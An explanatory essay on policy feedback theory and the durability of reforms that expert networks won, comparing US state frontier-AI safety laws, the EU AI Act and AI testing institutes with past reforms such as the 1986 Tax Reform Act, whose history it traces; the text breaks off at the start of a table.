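# Policy feedback and the survival of reforms won by elite networks, with the case of AI safety rules

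## What happens to a reform after experts win it

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later politics, including the politics of that policy itself. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some laws outlast the people who passed them while others are undone within a few years. The idea is especially relevant to reforms that a small group of specialists and officials won through argument and access, without a mass movement. Examples include the deregulation of American airlines in 1978 and the US Tax Reform Act of 1986. Since 2023, several governments have adopted rules or founded testing bodies for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and most of these came about in a similar way.

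A reform can weaken after it becomes law. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist then at the University of Virginia, followed six US reforms past their enactment in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), and most of them had weakened badly. In *Reinventing Reform*, a review of the book, Kamarck recognised the pattern from running the Clinton administration's programme to overhaul the federal government. The politicians behind a reform have often left office by the time it produces results. Reporters cover the vote closely, then lose interest in the years of carrying the law out unless something goes catastrophically wrong. The groups that lost keep their lobbyists and their grievances, and can come back to a later legislature when fewer people are watching. Patashnik saw a major threat in future Congresses granting favours to particular interests in this way, one at a time.

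### Elite networks and general-interest reforms

An elite network is a small set of experts, officials, legislators and funders who win a policy through expertise and access, without mass mobilisation. Its members may agree on little beyond the policy. The political scientist Peter Haas popularised a narrower term, "epistemic community", for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field who share beliefs about how it works and claim authority over policy in it.

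Such networks often win general-interest reforms, which spread modest benefits over the whole public while imposing costs on organised groups. Steven Kelman, in *How to sustain reforms*, ranks these among the hardest reforms to achieve, because they have no powerful interest group behind them and often run against the incentives of elected officials. Kelman had direct experience of such a reform, having helped lead the 1990s overhaul of federal purchasing that became one of Patashnik's six cases.

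The standard way of sorting these situations comes from James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, who in the 1970s classified policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. He matched each combination with its own kind of politics.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Client politics: a small group collects and nobody else notices, as with protected airline fares before 1978 |
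| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse a public with little at stake per head, as Ralph Nader did for car safety | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most expect to gain, as with Social Security |

AI safety rules seem at first to belong in the entrepreneurial cell, because everyone gains a little from a lower chance of disaster and the duties fall on very few firms. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* counts only a handful of companies covered by New York's law, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

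But this classification is open to dispute, partly because the cost may be too small to provoke the determined resistance that Wilson's scheme predicts. California's law, SB 53, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and the companies under its main duties have annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The benefits may also be less diffuse than they look. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did, and would create "a level playing field". Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* made a similar case for the New York law, arguing that companies want to be careful but lose time to rivals who skip steps. By this argument, some of the regulated firms benefit from the rules. Auditors would also gain paid work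 from an audit mandate (a legal duty to have an outside party examine a company's conduct or systems). Opponents deny that the burden stays with a few firms. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations warned that vague duties would chill innovation among a much wider group, the businesses that adapt other companies' models.

Wilson's categories depend on the costs and benefits that people perceive, so a policy can move from one category to another even if its text stays the same. Among AI safety rules, the disclosure duties best fit his entrepreneurial category. Audit mandates are closer to interest-group politics because they pay one identifiable group, auditors, and burden another, AI developers.

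### Five fates

A reform can fade or, worse, be repealed outright. Repeal is easy to see and date. In 1988, Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which charged older people for extra medical cover. Congress repealed it almost immediately, after wealthier pensioners protested against paying for cover they already had.

Erosion is the gradual weakening of a reform by later amendments, exemptions or lax enforcement, without repeal. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. Kamarck notes that by 2005 a presidential panel had counted more than 15,000 changes to the tax code since the act passed. Kelman reports that Patashnik calls one form of erosion "smothering", in which the original law stays on the books while new policies destroy its spirit.

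Policy drift occurs when a rule's effects change because the world has changed and the rule's text has not. The US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in 2009. A decade later, Congress had not changed it, and inflation had reduced what it could buy.

Other reforms barely survive. They stay in force and achieve some of their aims, but they have changed few people's incentives and last mainly because no one has tried hard to remove them. Kelman's own purchasing reforms are a fair example. Federal offices still bought everyday goods by credit card, and the old military specifications, which had run to 20 pages for chocolate chip cookies, were mostly gone. But the old interest groups remained, members of Congress still benefited from looking for scandals, and the culture of risk-taking that the reformers wanted never took hold. Kelman found almost nothing to disagree with in Patashnik's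 mixed verdict.

A policy is entrenched when it has become hard to remove for political, legal or economic reasons. Airline deregulation became entrenched because the agency that had defended the old system disappeared and new carriers invested in routes that made sense only under open competition.

These fates can be hard to tell apart. The "Freedom to Farm" Act of 1996 cut agricultural subsidies, but crop prices fell, and by 2002 Congress had restored substantial subsidies, nearly repealing the reform. Whether a reform counts as a survivor also depends on when it is judged. Kamarck, writing as Barack Obama took office, listed the trading system for acid rain emissions among the survivors, but its market collapsed within a few years. Counting the laws still in force will therefore overstate how many reforms lasted.

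### The AI measures in December 2026

Three US states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares these laws and finds that they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. His endorsement is notable because the institute usually favours light regulation.

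California's law came first, and later laws followed its pattern. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) defines a frontier developer as any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must then comply with it. The law sets no technical standard for the framework, but it does define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

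Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The public does not see these summaries. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports in *SB 53* (2025) that the state's Department of Justice expected enforcement to require only eight staff and about $2 million a year.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025 on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026 and brought the act close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million in the version legislators first passed to $1 million in the amended law.

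Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires an annual independent audit of whether a large developer complies with the law. Neither of the other two states requires this. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and reported that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

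The European Union's AI Act applies its stricter duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold as well, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. Much of the detail is in the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* stresses that neither binds firms or courts. Until a court rules, they are still the most authoritative reading of the Act.

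The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are public bodies that test advanced AI models. Their governments created them by executive decision, without a statute. LawAI, a legal research institute, has analysed a draft federal bill that would write CAISI into law, give it $100 million a year and move it out of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

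| Measure | What it requires or does | Whom it covers | When it takes effect | Who pushed for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework; a report with each new model; serious incidents reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; whistleblower protection | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations, with the heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | Senator Scott Wiener; the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action; Anthropic in support |
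| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework; incidents reported within 72 hours; a state oversight office | Developers above both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027 | Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and model reports; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if the danger is imminent; annual independent audit; whistleblower protection | Frontier developers, with the audit for those above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Senator Mary Edly-Allen, with sponsors from both parties |
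| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; for models with "systemic risk", also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, European Parliament and member governments |
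| US CAISI | Tests models and develops guidance and standards | Developers that agree to take part | Announced November 2023; current name since June 2025 | Biden's Commerce Department; Trump's kept and renamed it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and researches their risks | Developers that grant access | Founded November 2023; current name since February 2025 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, with expert advocates |

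The three state laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) considered the convergence more important than the remaining differences in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, though a federal law could still displace all of them.

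### Experts, unions, parents and voters

The expert origins of California's law are unusually clear. Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required shutdown mechanisms and outside audits, barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, and created a state board to oversee compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles without endorsing a bill, and Wiener drafted SB 53 around them. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) cite the report by name.

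The careers of the people involved look like a network too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Its author list records where contributors went next. One joined the California emergency services office that receives the incident reports. Two joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Cuéllar moved to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project moved to OpenAI. The same few dozen people can evidently end up writing the advice, administering the rule, funding the advocates and working for the firms the rule covers, though none of this implies impropriety.

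Access mattered even more for the testing bodies. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* traces the British institute to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates, at a time when politicians knew they understood little about AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. Leicht, a policy analyst sympathetic to the cause, argued in 2025 that the advocates had chosen to be an elite movement and that this choice was now hurting them. People told pollsters that they supported safety rules but did not list the issue among their priorities. Neither US party had made it part of its platform.

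That description leaves out some of SB 53's supporters. The Assembly committee listed more than fifty, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California and a council of ironworkers. The list also included several youth groups, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and the Parents Television and Media Council. The bill gave labour three of the fourteen seats on a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. But adding a name to a list takes an organisation very little effort, and all three official sponsors were advocacy groups. The unions and parents' groups are better described as allies of an expert campaign than as its source.

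The changes to the bill's text support that reading. The same list has nine organisations opposed to the bill, four of which would have dropped their opposition in return for changes. Although supporters outnumbered opponents by more than five to one, legislators responded to the opponents' concerns by removing the independent audits due to start in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and taking contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Some opponents quoted the working group against the bill, since its report had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Patashnik would probably recognise the trade. Such concessions weaken a general-interest law, but they often help it pass and can make it easier for the affected groups to live with afterwards.

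*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the audit requirement was also dropped in New York, after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. In Illinois the requirement passed despite a fierce technology lobby that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. The split among the companies may have mattered more there than any public pressure.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reported that the public largely backed candidates who favoured AI safety and opposed data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections. All three state laws had already been enacted by then, so this vote cannot have helped pass them, though it might help keep them. It is also unclear how much of the vote concerned safety, since a person who objects to a nearby data centre has no obvious stake in whether a developer files its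 incident reports on time.

California's rules are about to lose the governor who backed them. Newsom ordered new safety plans from state agencies in September 2026, two years after the veto (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations that followed in November would bring back mandatory outside oversight and add emergency shutdown powers. *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (The San Francisco Focal, 2 December 2026) describes a further order meant to entrench the framework before Newsom leaves in January. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026). That article reposts the governor's own announcement, and most of the praise in it comes from specialist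 AI policy groups. The two testing bodies have already been through a change of leader. Sunak left office in July 2024 and Joe Biden in January 2025, and their successors kept both institutes but removed the word "safety" from their names.

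## How a policy creates its own supporters

A law often survives a change of government because someone would object to losing it. The main explanation for these defenders in research on policy feedback is that the policy itself can create them. For example, a pension gives older people time and money for politics, and a new market rule can lead companies to build businesses that depend on it.

### From the tariff to a general theory

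The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described how a policy creates its own supporters in a 1935 book on the US tariff. Import duties encouraged industries that could not have existed without them, and those industries became "the fighting legions behind the policy". The losers adapted, ran out of means to keep fighting or went out of business. "New policies create a new politics," he wrote. *The Quest for Durability* (Jordan and Moore 2020), a study of European climate policy, opens with this passage.

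Wilson's fourfold scheme and an earlier one by the political scientist Theodore Lowi grew out of the same idea. Both matched each type of policy with its own type of politics. The political scientist Paul Pierson thought this too simple, because a single policy has many features that matter politically and its effects depend on the parties and institutions around it. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) pointed to a history of natural gas regulation in which one type of policy had produced different politics in different periods. He proposed that researchers study the mechanisms of feedback, and named two.

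A policy has a resource effect when it gives people money, jobs, access or organisation, or takes them away. After the American Civil War, the federal government paid pensions to Union veterans. As the pensions grew, more veterans joined their main association, the Grand Army of the Republic. Theda Skocpol showed in *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992) that the larger association took a closer interest in pension law and set up a committee in Washington to lobby for it. Sometimes the government supplies the organisation too. Federal officials helped launch the Farm Bureau, a farmers' lobby, and Pierson cites the economist Mancur Olson's view that the government created it.

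Interpretive effects change what people know or believe, or how they see themselves. People learn from a policy whether the government does anything for them, whether officials will treat them fairly and who else is in their position. A monthly pension payment makes the government's role obvious, but Suzanne Mettler found that people who claim tax credits for childcare or college fees often don't recognise them as government benefits. *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell, 2012) reviews two decades of research, including these findings.

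Resource and interpretive effects can work against each other. Civil War pensions built a strong lobby for veterans, but the system was corrupt, and its reputation helped delay universal public pensions in the United States for decades. Feedback can also undermine a policy when the policy's effects create opponents.

Policies change the government as well as the public. An agency set up to run a programme gains staff, expertise and a reason to defend its work. Researchers call this a state-capacity effect. The officials who ran Social Security, the US public pension, protected it from cuts during the Second World War, when it still had few pensioners to speak for it, and later pressed Congress to expand it.

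A lock-in effect occurs when people make commitments that would be expensive to undo. Under Social Security, for example, today's workers pay for today's pensions, so the programme has no savings that a government could hand back to them. If Congress moved workers into private accounts, they would have to save for their own retirement and keep paying for people who had already retired. The prospect of paying twice protects the programme even from politicians who dislike it.

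### Four links in the chain

A constituency is a group that gains from a policy, knows it, and can act politically to keep it. For a policy to create one that protects it, four things must be true:

1. The policy changes what a group has or wants.
2. The group notices.
3. The group can organise.
4. Decision-makers respond to it.

The process fails if any one of these steps fails. Lock-in is a partial exception, because a government may keep a policy that is hard to reverse even when nobody is lobbying for it.

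A policy may change too little to create supporters. The US Family and Medical Leave Act gives workers up to 12 weeks off for illness or family care, but the leave is unpaid and few people can afford to take it. Campbell reports that no constituency has emerged to protect or expand the Act.

People may also gain from a policy without noticing, especially if the benefit is hidden or its cause is hard to trace. One study found that people who had received a statement of their future Social Security pension knew more about the programme and had more confidence in it than people who had not. Many policies are harder to understand than a pension, so people rely on parties, journalists and interest groups to tell them what a law does.

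Some groups know what they have gained but are hard to organise. Students who campaign for better loan terms will probably have graduated before the terms improve, and most unemployed people find work before a campaign for higher benefits can help them. An organisation's structure also affects what it asks for. In Germany and Italy, pensioners in single-industry unions tended to resist pension cuts. Those in separate pensioners' unions, whose leaders had to balance the interests of many industries and age groups, were more willing to accept reform.

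Even a rich and well-organised group can lose its influence over decision-makers. For decades American banks collected fees for administering federal student loans, and they protected the arrangement with lobbying and campaign donations. The financial crisis of 2008 discredited them. Two years later Congress ended the arrangement and had the government lend to students directly.

### Pensioners, veterans and welfare recipients

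Social Security is the best-known evidence that a policy can create its own supporters. Older Americans were once the least politically active age group and became the most active. In a 2003 book, Andrea Campbell traced this change to the growth of the programme. Pensions gave older people money to donate and, by making retirement possible, time to volunteer. They also made people's welfare depend visibly on government decisions and gave interest groups an identifiable population to recruit. By the time of her 2012 review, older Americans received on average more than half their income from Social Security, and the poorest two-fifths relied on it for nearly all of theirs.

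The differences by income are the most persuasive part of this evidence. Richer people usually take more part in politics, but poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to vote, contact officials or donate with Social Security in mind, as one would expect if dependence on the pension drove the activity. When politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare in the 1980s and 1990s, older people sent a surge of letters to elected officials. No other age group did this, and the letters helped defeat the cuts.

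Dependence does not have this effect everywhere. Lynch and Myrskylä (2009) studied older people in 11 western democracies and found that those who relied most on public pensions were no more likely than others to oppose cutting them. People's general views of the welfare state mattered more. The American result may therefore be due in large part to the groups that mobilised pensioners, and not only to the size of the pensions.

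The GI Bill of 1944 paid for Second World War veterans to go to college or train for a job. Mettler (2005) found that veterans who used these benefits later participated more in civic and political life. The effect was especially strong among those who would probably not have gone to college otherwise. Education itself makes participation easier, but Mettler also found an interpretive effect. Veterans described feeling a duty to give something back to a country that had offered them an unexpected chance.

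The GI Bill evidence supports the full chain less strongly than it first appears. Veterans chose whether to use the benefit, and those who did may already have been more inclined to join things. Mettler also relied partly on what people remembered decades later. The study shows that the policy produced active citizens, but not that those citizens kept the policy in place. Many became active long after they had finished their education and stopped using the programme.

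Joe Soss avoided part of the selection problem by comparing two programmes that served similar poor families. Parents on cash welfare dealt with caseworkers who had wide and sometimes arbitrary control over their benefits, and came to see the whole government as arbitrary. Parents in Head Start, a preschool programme, helped to plan the curriculum and learned skills they could use in politics. Bruch and colleagues (2010) later found higher civic and political participation among people in Head Start, lower participation among those on cash welfare, and no clear effect from public housing.

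The welfare reform of 1996 did not produce the expected feedback. Congress put time limits on cash welfare and required recipients to work. Both changes were popular and dealt directly with what the public most disliked about the old system. If people judge a policy by its design, they should have viewed the new system more favourably. Soss and Sanford Schram (2007) found that the public became no more favourable to the programme, its recipients or the Democratic Party, which had helped to pass the reform.

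Soss and Schram explained this by describing welfare as visible but distant. Most Americans had strong opinions about it, but few received it or expected to, so they had no experience that might change their minds. Campbell adds that many people may not have known the law had changed. By this account, policy feedback failed at an early step because the reform changed little in most people's lives. The result is discouraging for experts who hope a better-designed policy will win public loyalty on its merits.

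The prescription drug benefit that Congress added to Medicare in 2003 did better. More than 80% of older people take at least one prescription medicine, and the programme was designed to help them immediately. It soon had supporters who would defend it. But the benefit came only through private insurers, and four years later it had not changed what older people thought about the government's role in health care.

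### Reforms without a mass of beneficiaries

General-interest reforms have no equivalent of the pensioners. Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that the ones that last create new interests and break up the old policy subsystem, meaning the agencies, legislators and interest groups that together ran the previous policy. In a market, competition can help by driving out firms that depended on the old rules.

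In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik said that durable policies encourage businesses or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse and that pay off only if the policy continues. Such policies also tend to divide their opponents and weaken the institutions that support that opposition. A company that has bought equipment or trained staff for the new rules would lose money if the old ones returned, so it has a reason to lobby for the reform even if it was once indifferent to it or fought against it.

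Expectations can therefore decide whether a policy lasts. Companies will invest heavily only if they believe the policy will last, and their investment makes it more likely to last. A reform can fail partly because companies expected it to be temporary and did not invest.

Patashnik's cases differ in how far the old arrangement disappeared and how much people had invested in the new one. Airline deregulation went furthest on both counts, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986 left the old way of making tax law intact. The federal purchasing reforms of the 1990s fall in between. Kelman notes that they won wide support among career officials, abolished a forum where technology suppliers had contested contract awards, and attracted some new interest groups. But the old interest groups and habits of caution survived.

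He gives little weight to opinion polls taken when a law passes. Most laws are too complicated for voters to have settled views on them, but interest groups study the details and quickly work out what they would gain or lose. If he is right, a few organisations that would suffer from a reform's repeal protect it better than broad public support does.

### What stops supporters from forming

Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, explain that general-interest reforms often lack defenders because each member of the public gains too little to organise. When such reforms do gain support, it is usually because institutions have changed in ways that favour the common interest, or because the law pays service providers who then want to protect their income. They also list several features of a law, present when it passes, that make either outcome less likely.

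| Obstacle at enactment | How it breaks the chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meagre resources | The policy barely changes what anyone has | The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was to concentrate aid on a dozen struggling cities. Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money, and nobody fought hard to keep it |
| Delayed benefits | People see costs before they notice any gain | Workers began paying Social Security tax in 1937, but retirement benefits were not due to start until 1942 |
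| Opponents keep their institutions | Decision-makers continue to hear from the losing side through the old channels | The Tax Reform Act of 1986 left the rules for passing tax bills unchanged |
| Narrow passage | Groups doubt that the policy will last, so they put off adapting to it | Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that laws passed over greater opposition were more likely to be amended later |

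Legislators often have good reasons to create these obstacles. Spreading the Model Cities money across the country let more members of Congress claim credit, which helped the bill pass but ruined the program's chances of building a constituency. Other laws are largely symbolic. They let politicians show support for a popular cause without imposing the burdens of real change, so they are unlikely to produce defenders.

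A policy can recover from a bad start. By the late 1930s Social Security was losing ground to a rival programme of aid for the elderly poor that paid out immediately. In 1939 Congress brought the first pensions forward to 1940, raised them and extended cover to surviving dependants. It made the programme more generous again in 1950. These changes turned a vulnerable law into the standard example of successful policy feedback, but they depended on the programme's supporters still controlling Congress.

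Supporters may not have long to make such repairs. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can Policy Feedback Inoculate Clean Transitions?* summarises advice from Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson for periods of intense party conflict. Advocates must first establish a policy, which means preventing opponents from undoing it before people have felt its effects. Only then should they try to entrench or expand it.

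After a law passes, opponents may try to change what people believe about it. Opponents of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay an extra $800 a year, when only the richest would. Support collapsed even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress later repealed the Act. Patashnik and Zelizer also warn that laws passed in a crisis are easier to attack once the crisis is over, because opponents can say that the reason for them has gone.

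Reconstruction, the federal effort to secure the rights of Black Americans after the Civil War, shows that a policy's supporters can be well organised and still lose if the government cannot or will not protect them. Black southerners won elections and built dense local organisations, so they knew what they had gained and could act on it. But unsympathetic federal courts ruled against the effort, and the government withdrew its troops from the South. White southerners then used violence and new laws to take away Black southerners' vote, and local organisations could not stop them without federal protection.

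Some of these problems are foreseeable. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain that analysts ask whether a proposal can pass but rarely whether it will build support afterwards. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik said it is a warning sign when a policy's beneficiaries are spread thinly across the population and its short-term losses fall heavily on particular groups.

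Jordan and Moore see the same difficulty across much of climate regulation, which imposes concentrated costs now for a widely shared benefit later. Most research on feedback has examined welfare programmes, which pay large sums to identifiable people. Its optimistic findings may not apply to regulation, which includes most AI safety rules.

### How far the theory has been tested

In 1993 Pierson called research on policy feedback "mostly anecdotal". Patashnik and Zelizer cite his later assessment that scholars had shown feedback was important but had made limited progress in predicting when it would occur.

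One reason is how researchers choose their cases. Campbell criticises the field for concentrating on policies where feedback appeared. This makes it impossible to tell which features caused the success, since failed policies may have had them too. Jordan and Moore similarly complain that researchers neglect "non-cases", policies popular enough to pass that then failed to last. Climate policy has plenty of them, as governments in Canada, Australia, Spain and elsewhere have cut back measures they had adopted. Patashnik's book is stronger because it includes failures, but its six reforms are too few to separate the effect of a law's design from the effects of their other differences.

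Feedback is also hard to distinguish from popularity that existed before the policy. Politicians tend to give generous, well-run programmes to groups that the public already respects, such as pensioners and veterans. If those groups later prove politically active and their programmes survive, the policy may deserve less credit than it seems to. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, is an example. From the start, the public liked its protection for people with existing illnesses and disliked its requirement to buy insurance. The protection survived, and Congress removed the penalty for not buying it. That outcome fits feedback theory, but one could also have predicted it from polls taken in 2010.

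In 2008 Oregon had room for only some of the people who wanted Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, so it held a lottery. Baicker and Finkelstein (2019) found that the chance to enrol raised turnout in that November's presidential election by about 7%. Because selection was random, earlier differences between the people selected and the rest cannot easily explain the increase. But the effect soon faded. Courtemanche and colleagues (2020) studied all the Affordable Care Act's insurance expansions together and found only a small increase in turnout that was not statistically significant.

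These results suggest that a benefit can draw people into politics, though often weakly and briefly. They do not show that the new voters protected the programme. Campbell described this as a general problem, writing that many studies "show the feed but not the back". In these studies, researchers find that a policy changed people, then assume that those people changed later policy.

Newer work has begun to measure later policy directly. In *Reform Begets Reform*, Abrokwa and Boadi‐Mensah compiled a database of 790 pension reforms in 183 countries between 2000 and 2024 to examine whether a recent reform affects the chance of another. A database this large avoids selecting only famous successes. It is less suited to showing why reforms follow one another, because an ageing population or a budget crisis could produce several in a row without any help from supporters of the first. Later reforms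 could also either build on earlier ones or dismantle them.

A law may have defenders who stay quiet until someone threatens it, because people care more about losing something than about gaining it. Michael Sances and Joshua Clinton (2021) found that the Affordable Care Act was more popular in states that had expanded Medicaid under it than in states that had not, but only after the 2016 election made repeal a serious prospect. When nobody is campaigning for a young law, it is therefore hard to tell whether it has no constituency or one that has not yet had a reason to act.

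## The Tax Reform Act of 1986 and the loss of its defenders

*The Incredible Durability of the U.S. Corporate Tax Rate* (Brannon and Gray, 2017) counts 17 major tax bills that Congress passed in the three decades after the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Each bill gave anyone with a stake in the Act a reason to defend it. Some parts of the Act survived almost unchanged, but its central bargain did not.

### Lower rates for fewer tax breaks

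Congress cut tax rates and made up the lost revenue by closing tax preferences, which are special deductions, credits and exemptions that let some people pay less tax than others on the same income. Budget officials call the revenue lost through these preferences "tax expenditures" because a tax break for home buyers costs the government about as much as a grant would.

By 1988 the Act had cut the top rate on individual income from 50% to 28%, replaced fourteen brackets with two, and cut the corporate rate from 46% to 34%. To pay for this, Congress abolished the investment tax credit, a subsidy for buying equipment, and began taxing capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) at the same rates as wages. It phased out the deduction for interest on credit cards and car loans. It also limited the use of "passive losses", which high earners had claimed on partnerships to wipe out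 the tax on their salaries. In *Tax Reform*, Steuerle, the economist who organised the Treasury's work on the Act, describes professionals with $300,000 of income and $290,000 of fake partnership losses who appeared in official tables as low-income taxpayers.

The reformers wanted the package to be revenue-neutral, raising as much money as the old law. According to Stewart's *The Politics of Tax Reform in the 1980s* (1991), officials estimated that over five years individuals would pay about $122 billion less and corporations about $120 billion more.

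Tax experts had wanted a reform like this for decades. Mehrotra and Bayer (2019), in *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform*, trace the idea to the economists Robert Haig and Henry Simons, whose definitions of income in 1921 and 1938 left little room for exemptions. Later scholars combined it with the case for lower rates, and two Democrats, Senator Bill Bradley and Representative Richard Gephardt, put both into a bill in 1982. Closing loopholes had also become attractive to both parties because many voters thought the large tax cuts of 1981 had favoured the rich and big corporations (Bipartisan Policy Center, *How the Tax Reform Act of 1986 Came About*).

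In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan asked the Treasury for a study of tax reform, due after that year's election, and members of Congress laughed. Steuerle believes the White House mainly wanted to keep taxes out of the campaign. The White House left the Treasury's staff alone, and they used that freedom to propose a comprehensive reform. James Baker, who became Treasury secretary in 1985, and his deputy Richard Darman turned the study into a presidential proposal and bargained with interest groups for support.

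Dan Rostenkowski, the Democrat who chaired the House Ways and Means Committee, got the bill through by keeping the deduction for state and local taxes. Reagan, by then fully committed, went in person to win over reluctant House Republicans. When the bill later came close to failing in the Senate Finance Committee, the Republican chairman, Bob Packwood, revived it with a plan to cut the top rate to 25% and abolish most deductions. The final bill passed the House by 292 votes to 136 and the Senate by 74 to 23.

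Steuerle thinks personal accountability helped the reform pass. Reporters declared it dead at least three times, but at each stage one identifiable person would have taken the blame for killing it. After Reagan signed the Act in October 1986, nobody was similarly responsible for keeping it intact.

### How the bargain came apart

The first challenge came three months later, in January 1987, when Jim Wright, the Democratic Speaker of the House, suggested postponing some of the rate cuts to reduce the budget deficit. Congress did not postpone them, but the deficit kept growing, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush broke a campaign pledge and accepted a new top rate of 31%. The 1990 law kept the top rate on long-term capital gains at 28%, which brought back a preference for investors. In 1993, under Bill Clinton, Congress added brackets of 36% and 39.6%, and the gap between the top rates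 on ordinary income and capital gains grew to more than 11 percentage points.

Congress then widened the preference by cutting the capital gains rate, to 20% in 1997 and 15% in 2003. Meanwhile, both parties had found tax breaks a convenient way to make social policy. Clinton used them to pursue his priorities while winning Republican votes, and Congress created credits for children and college fees in 1997. In 2004 Congress restored the deduction for state sales taxes, which the Act had abolished.

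Congress restored that deduction only temporarily, as it increasingly did with tax breaks. The tax code of 1985 had 25 expiring provisions, but by 2010 more than 141 were due to lapse within two years, according to *Lessons from the 1986 Tax Reform Act* (Fichtner and Feldman 2011). Each expiry date gives the beneficiaries a reason to return to Congress. Some scholars cited by Mehrotra and Bayer suspect that legislators like to keep valuable tax breaks uncertain because the affected groups then keep donating.

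The next big tax law, in 2017, capped the deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000 but created a 20% deduction for the owners of certain businesses. The 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, added tax breaks for tips, overtime pay and interest on car loans. The car loan break partly reverses the 1986 decision on consumer interest, at a cost of $31 billion over five years, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026*. Many of the new breaks expire after 2028.

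Tax expenditures as a share of GDP are the usual measure of how far Congress has narrowed the tax base. *Trends in Tax Expenditures, 1985-2016* (Rogers and Toder 2011) provides a series compiled from Treasury estimates, and *Trends in Tax Expenditures* (Calame and Toder 2021) extends it on the same basis.

| Year | Top individual rate | Top rate on long-term capital gains* | Corporate rate | Tax expenditures as a share of GDP |
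|---|---|---|---|---|
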